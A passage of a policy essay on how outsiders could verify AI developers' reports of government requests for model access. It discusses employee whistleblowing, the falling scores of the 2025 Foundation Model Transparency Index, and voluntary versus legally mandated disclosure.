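When neither side records a demand, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. Reuters learned about Yahoo's search of its customers' email mainly from former employees. A developer could make omissions from its report easier to spot by showing staff a draft. An engineer who had trained a model to refuse less often would notice if the line for custom models was empty. If the work was classified, the engineer could report the omission to an inspector general or a suitable congressional committee, but not to a newspaper. Employees are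 less able to check for demands made in a private conversation between an official and a chief executive, because they may not know it took place.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Outsiders can't check reports if companies stop publishing them, as several internet companies have done. AI developers may also be starting to publish less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

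Part of that fall reflects a harder test. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different mix of companies. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

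The gaps between companies were much larger than the fall in the average, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI scoring 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses depends mainly on its own choices, since market conditions neither force companies to disclose nor prevent them from doing so. If so, voluntary reports on requests for model access would give readers the most information about the developers most willing to disclose it.

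Several of the new indicators relate closely to model access. They cover a developer's five largest government contracts, its work with governments after a model's release, its commitments to governments, and its whistleblower protection policy. If a contract forbids a disclosure, the researchers generally still award the point, as long as the company makes the restriction clear. A report on model access could likewise state when a contract forbids an answer, which is more informative than leaving a blank.

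The index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is true or complete. But the researchers also tested an AI agent that could help outsiders look for omissions. It searched for public information about six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, it found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant results, so experts had to check its work. Similar agents could compare a developer's report with court records, contract databases and news stories, but they could not find a request that had left no public trace.

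A legal duty to report would cover reluctant companies and allow penalties for leaving out a demand. The EU's AI Act will provide some evidence of how well this works for AI developers. It requires them to publish a summary of their training data, one of the subjects they have disclosed least about, and its penalties took effect in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores in later editions. Ross reports that compulsory reporting seems to have strengthened some companies' culture of transparency.

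The decline in the index makes it risky to rely on voluntary reports alone. But a law requiring companies to report requests for model access would be harder to enforce than one about training data, because the government would be punishing companies for hiding its own requests. The Commerce Department would have little reason to fine a developer for failing to report a call from the White House. A law would work better if companies had to report to a legislature, a court or an independent agency that had not made the requests.
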